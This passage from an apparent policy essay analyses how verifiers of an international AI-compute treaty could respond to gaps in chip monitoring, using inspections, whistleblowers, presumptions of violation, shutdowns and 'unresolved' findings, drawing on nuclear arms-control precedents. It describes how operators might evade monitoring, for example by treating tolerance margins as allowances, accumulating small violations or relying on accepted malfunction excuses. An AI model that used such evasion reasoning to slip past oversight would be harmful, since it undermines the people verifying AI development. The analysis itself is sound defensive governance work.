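The simplest response is for the parties to decide in advance how much unexplained computation they will tolerate. There is a precedent for negotiating such a number. Instruments in the early 1960s could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so checking a test ban required inspections. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert and that both were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

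With a stated margin, no one has to investigate every minor fault. The margin does not have to make cheating impossible. Cankaya cites a standard result from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught is greater than the expected gain. If the operator would lose ten times as much by getting caught as it could gain by cheating, a detection rate just above 10% is enough.

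An operator may treat the margin as an allowance. Even a tolerance of 1% of the example site's annual chip-hours would permit about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP of hidden training. To stay below the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the tolerance would have to be about 0.08%, equivalent to running the whole site for seven hours a year. Baker and colleagues suggest applying part of a penalty, or applying it with some probability, when findings remain ambiguous, so that an operator cannot build up a large violation from many small ones. Over time, however, this would also penalize an honest operator with unreliable equipment.

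### Interviews and whistleblowers

Staff can provide evidence that the sensors missed. Baker and colleagues list the people who would be involved in undeclared work at a known site: the researchers who carry it out, anyone who alters permitted work to hide it, the officials who order it, and the people who manage the cluster. After a gap, an interviewer could ask the cluster's managers separately what ran on the chips and compare their answers with the logs.

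A report from a member of staff can be especially useful in combination with other evidence. Suppose staff would report 30% of real violations and falsely report 1% of innocent gaps. A report would then have a likelihood ratio of 30. It would raise the 9% probability of a violation after the detector alarm to about 74%. The report would add nothing if the informant had only heard about the alarm.

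Silence from staff is harder to interpret. If 50 people knew about a hidden run and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it is 64%. With ten people, it is 18%. These figures are probably too high, because an operator would choose loyal people and could threaten all of them at once.

Baker and colleagues suggest that all employees could visit the verifier for the same length of time, so that nobody can pick out the whistleblower. They also suggest letting staff describe a suspected violation but not hand over models, data or code, and making rewards depend on independent confirmation to discourage false allegations. They advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. Personnel programmes need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that punishes informants.

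### Special inspections

The verifier could also investigate the affected site much more closely than usual, for example by inspecting more chips, re-running more of the logged requests or interviewing more staff. The IAEA sometimes responds to ambiguous findings by remeasuring a facility's whole inventory, which is slow and expensive. The cost to the operator is partly an advantage, because it encourages operators to maintain their monitoring equipment.

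If this did not explain the gap, the investigation could become more intrusive. Automated tests that normally report only whether the work complied could release more detail, and more people could look at the operator's declarations. At the last stage, the verifier would read the operator's code. Daley warns that access good enough to reassure one side may also reveal secrets which that side can exploit, so an operator may have an honest reason to refuse. Inspections also have to start before the logs expire.

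### Presuming a violation

The rules could put the burden of proof on the operator and treat any unexplained gap as a violation. This would remove the reward for destroying evidence. But if only one gap in 1,000 hides training, 999 of every 1,000 such findings would be wrong. Even if the verifier acted only on gaps where a detector raised an alarm, about ten findings would be wrong for each correct one.

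A narrower presumption is easier to defend. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can take a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement could also make refusal itself a violation. The board made the second kind of finding against Iran in June 2025, citing its failure to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. It separately found that the agency could not verify that no diversion had taken place. For compute, the agreement could require operators to preserve logs, admit inspectors within a day and produce the data behind any hash the verifier had received. An operator who refused would be in breach regardless of what the chips had been used for.

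Even this rule can punish conduct that has an explanation other than concealment. Iran says it refuses access because of the threat of further attacks, and an outside observer cannot tell how much of the refusal comes from that threat and how much from a wish to hide something. An honest operator may also have lost its records. The penalty for missing records should therefore be smaller than the penalty for forbidden training, but large enough to deter operators from destroying evidence.

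### Switching chips off until monitoring returns

A shutdown is the most effective way to limit what can happen during a gap. If the example site's chips lost power ten minutes after monitoring failed, they could perform at most about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP in that time, compared with 10^25 in 72 hours. The verifier could easily check the shutdown against the billing meter.

The cost of stopping the chips when monitoring fails depends on how often it fails. The example site earns about $39 million a day in serving revenue, so a 72-hour shutdown would cost its operator about $117 million. Failures totaling one day a year would cost roughly 0.3% of annual revenue, which might be acceptable, but customers who depend on the service could suffer more than the operator. An intruder or a rival could also disable the monitors to stop the chips.

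Baker and colleagues would reserve shutdowns for extreme cases, as a precaution while the verifier investigates a suspected violation. A shutdown stops any forbidden work at declared sites, but it does not show what work was already done or retrieve weights that have already been copied elsewhere. It can also destroy evidence in the servers' working memory, so the verifier should copy that memory first if possible.

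A less drastic rule would let the chips keep serving customers but cut the fast links between groups. Each group of 256 chips could then do at most 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP on its own model in 72 hours. That would still permit fine-tuning, and operators who serve one model across several groups would lose some of their service. Baker and colleagues also recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, because whoever can switch off a country's AI chips has a great deal of power over that country. The parties would have to approve an automatic shutdown in advance, when they agree on what would trigger it.

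### Wrongful accusations and tolerated excuses

Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of the danger of escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. A wrongful accusation harms an agreement even if it leads only to an argument. The accused operator learns that honest cooperation does not protect it, so it has less reason to provide records next time. Other members begin to doubt the verifier's true findings as well. Alvira describes how Iran accused the head of the IAEA of partiality after the events of June 2025.

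Accepting excuses does damage more slowly. Suppose the monitoring system detects 87% of hidden runs, but the verifier accepts a claim of malfunction in nine cases out of ten. An operator that hides a run then has only about a 9% chance of being held responsible, and it will plan on that figure. Each accepted excuse also adds to the record of apparently innocent faults, which makes the next excuse more plausible. A verifier can limit this by checking excuses against physical evidence, such as the failed part or the utility's record of a power cut, and by comparing each operator's failure rate with that of similar sites. An operator with five times as many unexplained gaps as its peers needs closer attention, even if each explanation is believable.

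Cankaya recommends agreeing on a procedure in advance. This helps because nobody yet knows whom the rules will favour. Daley imagines a joint technical body that compares records and requests access, under rules that already define a serious breach and its consequences. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a simple request for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those in earlier arms control agreements. The verifier would move on to more intrusive checks only if the answer was inadequate.

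Cankaya wants this procedure to end reliably in a finding of either technical error or malice, but that may be impossible. The loss of the Karaj recording still has both an innocent explanation and a suspicious one, and no later inspection could show which is true. An agreement therefore needs a third possible finding, "unresolved", with consequences that don't require proof that the operator cheated. The verifier could add the maximum computation possible during the gap to the operator's running total of unexplained computation, require a second independent monitor at the site, and shorten how long the chips may keep running after the next monitoring failure.
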